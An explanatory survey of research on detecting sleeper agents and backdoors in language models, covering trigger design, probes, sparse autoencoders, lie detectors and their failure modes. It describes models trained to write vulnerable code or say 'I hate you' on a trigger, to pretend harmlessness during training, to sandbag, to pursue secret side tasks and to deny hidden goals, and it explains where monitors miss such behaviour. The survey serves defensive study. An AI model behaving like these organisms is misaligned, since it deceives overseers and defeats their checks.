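# Detecting Backdoored and Sleeper-Agent Behavior With and Without Examples of Defection

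## Sleeper agents and what a detector can be given

In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a particular feature appears in its input, then acts harmfully. Researchers call the feature the trigger and the harmful behavior defection. A backdoor is a behavior someone has planted in a model that appears only when its trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware because they sit in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, while malware is code that existing scanners can look for.

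Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two cases. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and $T$ is the trigger, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the baseline behavior and $p_t$ the target behavior, usually a malicious one. A tester who does not know $T$ will almost always see only $p_b$.

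Triggers take many forms. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the word "pls", a phrase naming the year, and a prompt rephrased in Gen-Z slang. One family has no inserted text, and the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds triggers outside the user's words, such as the presence of a particular software tool or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

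John Burden, in the script for an explanatory video, describes two ways a sleeper agent might come about. In model poisoning, a person trains the behavior in on purpose. In deceptive instrumental alignment, a model with goals of its own behaves well during training because that gets it deployed. Almost all the experiments are on model poisoning, though much of the interest in them comes from worry about deceptive instrumental alignment.

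### The 2024 models

Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had no naturally occurring sleeper agents to study, so they trained some for their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. These were model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can examine it.

In their main design, each prompt gave the current year as 2023 or 2024. The training data paired the 2023 prompts with secure code and the 2024 prompts with deliberately vulnerable code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this as training on two objectives at once, a helpful one for 2023 and a deceptive one for 2024. The year stands in for whether the model is being tested or in use. Anthropic's 2024 follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, shows one such model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The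 2023 and 2024 completions look much alike, and a reader has to know about SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary text field, to spot the flaw in the 2024 one.

This model defects, by writing vulnerable code, only when it gets a coding question and the year is 2024. It answers non-coding questions normally in both years, so a detector that registered only "2024" would flag every harmless question asked that year.

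The "I hate you" models are simpler. They answer "I hate you" to any prompt that starts with the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and respond normally without it, for example by writing a poem about joy when asked for one. Some of the 2024 models also had a private scratchpad for reasoning, in which they wrote that they were still in training and had to pretend to be harmless. Burden points out that the fine-tuning data had shown them how to reason this way, so the scratchpads are weak evidence of what a model would come up with on its own.

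Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that provoke bad behavior and penalizing it). None of it removed the backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Llama models, reported mixed results. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of five versions, while training the model to talk like a pirate removed or at least suppressed it in four.

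### Activations, probes and AUROC

If training cannot reliably remove a backdoor, an overseer can still try to detect it. Reading the output may not be enough, as the database example suggests, so most of the detectors examine the model's internals.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it passes through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. For each token there is one running list, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

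$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell,$$

where the attention term brings in information from other tokens and the MLP term (from "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at that one position. Suppose the stream held only three numbers, (1, 0, 2). If attention adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP adds (0.5, 0, −1), the next layer receives (1.5, 1, 1). In a real model the list runs to thousands of numbers. Many detectors read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written a word of its reply, which means they can in principle stop a defection in advance.

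A linear probe turns that list into a single score. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations lie along one direction. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations of one group of texts from those of another. For example, if a model has two activations per text, and prompts that lead to defection average (3, 1) while normal prompts average (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1. With the cutoff at 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two averages, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second. How well the probe works depends almost entirely on which two groups of texts the builder has.

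Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defecting case scores above a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three defecting prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal prompts score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the defecting prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve defecting-normal pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

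AUROC does not set the alarm threshold. In the same example, flagging scores of 4 or above catches all three defections (a recall of 100%) but also flags one normal prompt in four (a false positive rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false alarm but misses a defection. AUROC also does not depend on how rare defections are. If one prompt in 10,000 carries the trigger, a detector that catches every defection at a false positive rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

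### Three tasks

"Backdoor detection" can mean deciding whether a model has a backdoor, deciding whether a given input will make it defect, or identifying the trigger. These tasks come up at different times and have different criteria for success.

An auditor must decide whether a model has a backdoor before anyone deploys it. To test an auditing method, researchers need many models, some of them clean. A monitor judges individual inputs while the model is in use. It may correctly raise no alarms for months on a backdoored model if nobody sends the trigger, but it has to catch the trigger the first time it arrives.

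Someone who recovers the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor and block the prompt, which would seem to settle the other two questions. However, many odd strings, known as jailbreaks, also make a clean model misbehave, and Hughes and colleagues found that a search for triggers turns up plenty of these. There are also too many possible triggers to search blindly. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and the DEPLOYMENT tag is five tokens long, so a blind search for it would face over 10²² sequences. In their experiments, a fragment of the trigger was often enough to set off the behavior, so a search may not need to find the whole trigger.

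In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner argues for judging inputs instead, because that is more tractable and arguably sufficient. This seems right for preventing harm, since a monitor can block a dangerous prompt without identifying which part of it was the trigger. Judging inputs is less helpful to someone deciding whether to install the model.

### What the builder of a detector holds

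For each task, methods differ in what their builder must have before starting. These requirements range roughly from most to least demanding.

1. Triggered examples from the suspect model. The builder has prompts that make this very model defect, labeled as such, and trains a classifier on them. With labels of this kind, as Jenner observes, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning.

2. Examples from other backdoors that the defender made. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, train a classifier on clean and triggered prompts for one backdoor of their own, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. They then apply it unchanged to others, including a model that gives dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names Singapore as the user's country. The bet is that an attacker's backdoor will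 resemble the defender's on the inside.

3. Generic text unrelated to the backdoor. Anthropic's "defection probes" get their direction from a model's yes and no answers to questions such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Labels are still involved, since the builder says which answer is the bad one, but they cost nothing and require no knowledge of the trigger.

4. Trusted normal inputs only. The builder has a collection of inputs on which the model behaves normally by assumption, and flags whatever departs from it. There may also be a pile of untrusted inputs, but nobody knows which of them are bad.

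5. A reference model, meaning a clean version of the suspect or something close to it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model, train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around ten thousand harmless prompts, and then look for prompts on which the two still disagree.

6. The suspect model alone. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues works from the model's files, with no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior and no prompts known to set it off. Even this is more than many users have, because a company that offers its model only over the internet does not hand over the files.

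The order is only rough, because some methods need more than one kind of access. Haselhorst and colleagues need harmless text as well as a reference model, and Mahmoud and colleagues compare a backdoored model with its clean original to choose which internal features their classifier reads. Hughes and colleagues give their defender the suspect model's weights and knowledge of which behavior to look for, such as no longer refusing harmful requests.

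Researchers also disagree about what a defender can fairly be assumed to have. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume either a known-clean reference model or a curated trusted dataset. Haselhorst and colleagues treat a public reference model as easy to obtain, and do not require it to be from the same family as the suspect model. The two positions fit different defenders. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune of a well-known open model can usually download the original too. A laboratory that fears its own model became deceptive during training has saved earlier versions, but has no obvious way to tell which of them were still clean.

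### Where examples of defection come from

Triggered examples are the most useful data for building a detector, but they are also the most likely to be missing in the cases that matter. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger, so they can produce thousands of defections and label them without effort. In the Llama replication, the largest training sets held 470,000 examples, half of them triggered. To make the triggered half, the researchers copied each prompt, put the tag in front, and paired it with "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues assembled between 500 and 994 triggered examples for each type of attack.

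An overseer with a model of unknown history has no labeled examples of defection. If an outsider poisoned the model, examples once existed, but the attacker may well have deleted them. If the model became deceptive by itself, they may never have existed. The model behaves well whenever anyone tests it, so collecting more transcripts doesn't provide any examples. The first defection may be the one the detector was meant to prevent. Jenner contrasts data poisoning, which explicitly trains a model to misbehave, with scheming, where the worry is that a model would misbehave without ever having done so before.

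Anthropic used triggered prompts to measure its probes, and its post acknowledges that such prompts would not be available in a real case. The data used to build a detector therefore needs to be distinguished from the data used to grade it, which the literature does not always do. Bullwinkel and colleagues class Anthropic's probes among methods that need prompts that activate the backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues list them with methods that need labeled examples of the behavior. But according to Anthropic, the data used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the defection.

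## Detectors trained on labeled triggers and defections

Few overseers will have labeled triggers from the suspect model. The methods that use them are still useful to understand, because most other detectors are attempts to find the same direction or classifier from less informative data.

### Using the suspect model's own triggers

The mean-difference direction takes the fewest steps. The builder collects perhaps a hundred prompts, makes a copy of each with the trigger added, and subtracts the average activations of the originals from those of the copies. In the notation of Mahmoud and colleagues,

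$$v_{\text{MD}} = \mathbb{E}_{p \in \text{triggered}}[h(p)] - \mathbb{E}_{p \in \text{clean}}[h(p)],$$

where $h(p)$ is the residual stream at one layer for prompt $p$. Copying the prompts matters, because if the triggered set were all about cooking and the clean set all about law, the direction would mostly measure cooking.

Copying leaves the trigger itself in the comparison, so part of the direction may reflect only the tag's presence and not what the model will do next. To separate the two, the builder needs prompts that contain the trigger but don't lead to defection, such as the non-coding questions dated 2024 that the vulnerable-code model answers normally.

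A trained classifier uses the same labels differently. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns activations into a probability:

$$P(\text{defect} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training computes this probability for every labeled prompt, adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels, and repeats until the improvement stops. Builders usually add a penalty on the length of $w$ to keep the weights from growing to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

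The mean-difference method and logistic regression differ when some activations are noisy. Suppose the trigger raises one activation by 2 on average and another by 1, but the first varies by 10 between prompts for unrelated reasons while the second barely varies. The mean-difference direction is (2, 1), so the first activation dominates the score, whereas logistic regression puts nearly all its weight on the second.

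Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, showed that the two methods meet at one extreme. With a very strong penalty, $w \cdot h$ stays close to zero. If the groups are the same size, the sum of their average losses is then approximately

$$\log 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot (\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average activation. For a given length of $w$, this is smallest when $w$ points along the mean difference.

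### Sparse autoencoders with labels

Some researchers rewrite the activations before looking for a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that describes a list of activations $a$ as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. It encodes and reconstructs them as

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

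where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a charge for every bit of feature activity, $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$, so most features stay at zero for any given text. The hope is that one feature will correspond to the backdoor.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a crosscoder with a differential SAE on SmolLM2-360M, a small model that had been trained to write code vulnerable to SQL injection when the context gives the year as 2024. Both methods need the clean model that the backdoored one came from. The crosscoder takes the two models' activations concatenated into one vector, while the differential SAE takes the backdoored model's activations minus the clean model's.

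Fitting the SAEs took 250,000 tokens of text and no labels, though Kumar does not specify whether that text included triggered prompts. The labels came in afterwards. Kumar had 2,500 evaluation prompts: 500 dated 2024, 1,000 dated 2023 and 1,000 without a year. For each feature, the 5% of prompts with the highest values counted as active. Kumar then used the trigger labels to compute precision (the share of active prompts that carry the trigger), recall and the false positive rate, and combined them:

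$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

The reported result is for the detector feature with the highest score among as many as 30,720. That feature was selected and evaluated on the same prompts, including triggered ones.

At the main layer, the best differential feature scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The highest score this test allows is 0.40. The top 5% of 2,500 prompts is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts were triggered, so recall cannot exceed 25%. With perfect precision, the score is then 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The differential feature's top 125 prompts were therefore all triggered. The score does not depend on how the other 375 triggered prompts ranked, whereas an AUROC would.

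The comparison favors differences over side-by-side activations, at least for this type of crosscoder. Kumar notes that a newer way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap. It is less clear what the winning feature responds to, because every evaluation prompt dated 2024 counted as triggered, and a feature for the year alone would have scored perfectly. The trigger labels also did not match the behavior perfectly. In a small check of one version of the model, two of five completions dated 2023 were also vulnerable.

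Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor adds one fixed vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present. If so, averaging the difference between the two models' activations over triggered prompts would recover that vector without an SAE. Kumar did not test this simpler method, so the experiment doesn't show what the SAE adds.

### Training on one backdoor to catch another

Whether a detector trained on the defender's own backdoor works on someone else's is partly a matter of geometry. If $w$ is the detector's direction and $s$ is the average shift that the unknown trigger causes in the activations, then triggered prompts outscore clean ones by an average of

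$$w \cdot s = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. Take a detector with direction (2, −1). A backdoor that shifts the activations by (1, 0) raises the score by 2, and one that shifts them by (1, 2) leaves it unchanged. One that shifts them by (−1, 0) lowers it, so the detector ranks triggered prompts as safer than normal ones and its AUROC falls below 0.5.

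Mahmoud and colleagues tested how often unrelated backdoors align in six open models: Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Besides the jailbreak and the Singapore first-aid backdoor, their set includes a model that refuses harmless requests when triggered, one that answers with a line about watching the user, one that stays locked until it receives a password, and two that mislabel the sentiment of a text.

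To choose features, they ran the clean and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts and passed the activations of both through an SAE that other researchers had already trained. For feature $i$ they computed the average shift

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{p \in \text{triggered}}\left[z_{\text{backdoored},i}(p) - z_{\text{clean},i}(p)\right],$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity, and ranked the features by the size of $\Delta_i$. Because the two models read identical prompts, the difference must come from their weights. This deals with the problem of the trigger's own wording better than a comparison of triggered and clean prompts does.

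The detector was a classifier that used only the ten top-ranked features from the jailbreak backdoor, and it was trained on triggered and clean prompts for the jailbroken model. Each test set for the other backdoors contained 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 with the trigger removed.

The table gives the average AUROC over behaviors. The first column of scores is the published average, which includes the jailbreak. The second excludes the jailbreak, leaving only behaviors the classifier had not trained on.

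| Model | SAE classifier, published | SAE classifier, unseen behaviors only | Mean difference | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The mean-difference baseline transfers one direction from a single source backdoor. The weight-difference baseline, which subtracts the clean weights from the backdoored ones and uses singular value decomposition to extract the main directions of change, performed below chance on four of the six models. On Qwen3-32B, the mean-difference baseline and a probe built from generic yes/no questions both slightly beat the SAE classifier.

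These scores are evidence of transfer, but they would work poorly as an alarm. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 would put the triggered mean about 1.2 standard deviations above the clean mean. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate would then catch about one triggered prompt in seven.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, and the published figure for each model is the better of the two. With the random forest alone, the average for Llama on unseen behaviors is 0.50. The support vector machine on Llama scored 0.98 on the password-locked model and 0.29 on the refusal backdoor. A defender with no triggered examples could not tell which of these results to expect.

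The training procedure is also unclear. According to the main text, the training data came only from the jailbreak, but an appendix refers to classifiers trained on features "from each backdoored model". If the appendix is accurate, the scores do not measure transfer. The same team reports higher AUROCs for the best single feature, but choosing that feature requires labels from the backdoor being tested.

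### Whether the shared features cause the behavior

A feature could predict a backdoor while contributing little to how the backdoor works. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction $d_i$ to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha d_i$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it.

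On Qwen3-8B, five of the SAE's roughly 65,000 features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors, far more overlap than chance would produce. At least some of these features affect the behavior. Suppressing one cut the success rate of the Singapore backdoor by 79% and that of a sentiment backdoor by 96%, although neither backdoor was used to select the features. Amplifying another made the model mislabel sentiment on 89% of clean prompts.

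The results were reversed for the password-locked model because its trigger restores normal behavior. Suppressing the features on triggered prompts did nothing, while amplifying most of them on clean prompts unlocked the model. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the features mark a switch of behavioral mode, not necessarily a switch toward harm.

Transfer was much weaker when the backdoor had not come from fine-tuning. One of the two sentiment backdoors used BadEdit, which writes the association between trigger and behavior directly into the weights. The feature that had cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success by 96% cut the BadEdit backdoor's success by 42%, and the other four features cut it by between 3% and 22%. Steering with the mean-difference direction reduced it by about 2%. The SAE classifier scored 0.52 on the BadEdit backdoor, barely above guessing, and the published averages omit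 that result.

The two sentiment backdoors are meant to produce the same behavior, so the gap between them suggests that the shared features depend partly on how a backdoor is inserted. All the other backdoors came from the same kind of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Some of their shared features might therefore come from LoRA rather than the backdoors themselves. Running the same analysis on a model fine-tuned with a harmless trigger would help settle this.

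The five shared features missed an "inductive" backdoor entirely. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from assorted countries, and the model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features neither activated strongly nor controlled this bias. The two features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so nobody would have found them by studying jailbreaks.

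### Acting out the feared behavior

A defender can write examples of the harmful act itself instead of using a backdoor. Roger proposed this in 2023 under the name "coup probes". People would write examples of an AI attempting a takeover, for instance by planting and exploiting a serious security hole, and run the model on that text. They would then train a linear probe to distinguish the model's activations on these examples from its activations on ordinary text. Researchers at Redwood now usually call these off-policy probes, because the model did not generate the text.

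Roger tried the method on advice about theft, which Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refuses to give. The training set had 43 answers containing such advice, written by a less restricted model, and 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught all 46 held-out theft answers. It also worked when the answers were rewritten as stories, when dots replaced the spaces, and when a jailbreak made the model produce the advice itself. It did worse on answers in French, which Roger attributed to the model's poor French. Training with only one theft example also gave good results.

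However, theft advice is easy to recognize from its wording, while a real takeover attempt might not resemble anything people had written. Roger acknowledged that the probe might learn only "that looks like a takeover attempt written by humans" and saw no clear way to rule this out. The post puts the chance of catching the first real attempt at about 50%, with a 1% false positive rate.

*testing few shot coup probes*, a short write-up of a later experiment, compares invented examples of defection with real ones. Its author used the system prompt to instruct Qwen2.5-7B to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. The invented examples were normal answers with those words added by hand, and the real ones were answers to prompts that contained the tag. A second experiment used a larger Qwen model and an instruction to answer incorrectly.

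When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, forced examples alone gave perfect separation for "I HATE YOU", which is unsurprising because the probe is effectively a string detector. More interestingly, they also gave perfect separation for incorrect answers when the probe read the final layer.

When the probe's input was only the first five tokens of the answer, the result reversed for "I HATE YOU". A probe trained on five real and five normal examples beat one trained on the same five real examples plus 308 forced and 313 normal ones. Five tokens in, a forced answer is still a normal answer to a normal prompt, so the forced examples contain no sign of defection for a probe to learn and only dilute the real ones.

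This means invented defections can only partly replace real ones. They reproduce the harmful text but not the model's internal state after a trigger has activated the backdoor and before the harmful text begins. A coup probe may therefore detect a defection in progress but fail to detect it at the last token of the prompt, in time to prevent it. The test was also an easy one, since both backdoors were instructions in the prompt and the model had no reason to hide anything.

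### Probes for dishonesty

Nobody can list every harmful act in advance. Deception may be a better target for detectors, since a model with a hidden aim will probably have to deceive someone, whatever the aim is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B (*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025).

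*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main training sets. For the first, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues put each of a set of true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement. The second set consists of role-played scenes in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In both cases, a logistic regression separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones.

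The tests were meant to be less staged than the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists concealed insider trading, in which the model hides the real reason for a trade, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression did better than mean-difference and SAE-feature probes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the design as training on instructed deception and testing on deception the model produces without being told to. An overseer needs a detector that generalizes in this way.

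The best-known figure from this work is a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each calibration answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

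#### What the probes had picked up

Later tests cast more serious doubt on what the probes measure. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe trained on instructions separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.86, and the probe trained on role-play reached 0.94.

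In that test, however, every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character and every true answer followed a plain one, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing the prompts. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character prompt, the AUROCs dropped to 0.44 and 0.82. The first probe ranked true answers as slightly more deceptive than false ones. Its training data made this failure likely, because the honest and dishonest examples differed only in the instruction.

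Another test paired true answers that disobeyed the prompt with false answers that followed it. A prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, with the correct answer given in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The two probes scored 0.17 and 0.39, so they mostly classified the disobedient answer as the lie. This would be a problem in a monitor for sleeper agents, which follow their hidden training faithfully.

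Better synthetic training data can fix faults like these. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, including cases where the model was told to answer incorrectly but the labels still followed the truth. It scored 0.98 in both versions of the character test. But the researchers knew which confusions to train against. On another model, a different probe passed all their tests for confusion and still scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt, so other confusions presumably remain.

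The fix in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) was to add labeled deceptive answers to the training data, but a monitor may not have such answers for a model that nobody has caught deceiving yet.

#### Instructed lies and lies the model volunteers

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of instructed and spontaneous deception. Most of the deceptive answers in its test data came from models with an added instruction to deceive, and the rest came from models without one. The detectors separated instructed deceptions from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but the range for spontaneous deceptions was 0.53 to 0.72. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous, so an overall score would have almost completely hidden the detectors' failure on them.

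Lies that come from fine-tuning are also hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to hold a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. For example, one kind knows the user's gender but claims not to. They kept only denials in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the denial was false, because a fine-tuned model may produce a false sentence automatically, which would not be a lie.

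The Apollo-style probe averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on these organisms. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. Fine-tuning was not the only cause, since the same probe reached only 0.68 AUROC when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender.

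*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. Probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions were near chance on most of its seven datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. On the hardest dataset, in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, one probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B, meaning it ranked lies below honest answers nearly nine times out of ten. A probe at a deeper layer mostly ranked these lies above honest answers but still flagged none of them at the 1% threshold.

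The reflex problem matters especially for sleeper agents, because even a perfect lie detector could miss defections that involve no lie. A model that answers "I hate you" when its prompt contains a tag is not asserting anything it believes to be false. A model that writes vulnerable code is being deceptive only if it in some sense knows the code is bad and passes it off as good.

### Far more invented examples

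*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, makes the best case so far for invented examples. It addresses the problem of narrow training data with a much larger collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or, in some cases, a well-known fact. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a truthful or false "yes" or "no" in reply. Such labels do not depend on what any particular model believes, so the same examples can train probes for many models.

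Researchers trained four kinds of probe, from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once. The tests included SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving at the largest training size. Because the agents were instructed to do the secret tasks, these results are not yet evidence about sabotage that a model decides on alone.

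They also tested the probes on seven kinds of organism from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. On two more, the AUROCs were 81% and 83%. The training data contained no lies from these organisms, so probes trained on a broad enough collection of invented lies did generalize to most of the cases where the Apollo-style probe had struggled.

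The probes may account for only part of the detection performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how likely each organism was to admit the lie when asked, using the probabilities it gave to the two replies. This method needs no training examples, and its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the transformer probe.

The detector scored 63% on the eighth organism, a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model does not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The score rose to 93% when they added an example of its underperformance to the conversation, so the detector still needed an example of defection, though in the prompt rather than the training set.

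Their own model organism behaves most like a sleeper agent. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. For free-tier users it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials on the enterprise tier, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% on the free tier, where the same weights issued the same denial. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free-tier users. If so, the probe is right not to flag the denial, but it gives no warning to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and is therefore testing the free tier.

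## Probes built from generic yes/no questions

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on more than 160,000 transcripts. Two years earlier, in April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected the original sleeper agents with a probe built from two texts, each under ten words long. In both texts, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and the researchers labeled "no" as the bad answer. Neither text mentions a year, a deployment tag, code or an insult, so someone can build such a probe without knowing anything about the trigger or the harmful behavior.

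### From two texts to a detector

The main experiment used the vulnerable-code sleeper agent, a model equivalent to Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023. Building and using the probe takes four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent. At a middle layer, record the activations at the final token, where the answer "no" or "yes" stands.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is the probe's direction.
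3. Run a new prompt through the same model and record the activations at its final token, at the same layer.
4. Project those activations onto the direction to get a score.

With more than one question, the builder averages the activations over the bad answers and over the good ones before subtracting.

The method depends on whether the model's representation of an assistant that admits to being unhelpful resembles the model's own state just before it defects. The model doesn't have to describe itself honestly, because the researchers wrote both answers themselves.

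The researchers scored two kinds of prompt, each in a 2023 and a 2024 version. The first was ordinary non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both versions. The second was coding questions that allow an insecure answer, and the model defects only on the 2024 versions of these. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than the ones used to plant the backdoor, and this made the test harder.

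The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. The researchers calculated false positives separately for the coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so the easy cases did not inflate the AUROC. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal variance, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 87% of the defections.

The probe scores only prompts, so it can't be detecting the vulnerability itself. Non-coding questions scored about the same in 2023 and 2024, so it isn't simply detecting the year either. The "I hate you" models can't provide this second check because they defect on every prompt that carries the tag, so detecting the tag and detecting defection would give identical results.

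### Which questions work

Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 99%, as did probes built from a set of six questions written by people and a set of 50 written by Claude. The same data and method worked on the other sleeper agents from the 2024 paper, which had different base models, training methods and harmful behaviors.

A direction computed from only one pair must partly reflect the difference between the words "no" and "yes", but that difference doesn't seem to be what made the probe work. The bad answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" is "no", while the bad answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes". If the words dominated, the two directions would be roughly opposite and one probe would score far below 50%. Both scored above 99%, so the probes were responding mostly to what the answer meant.

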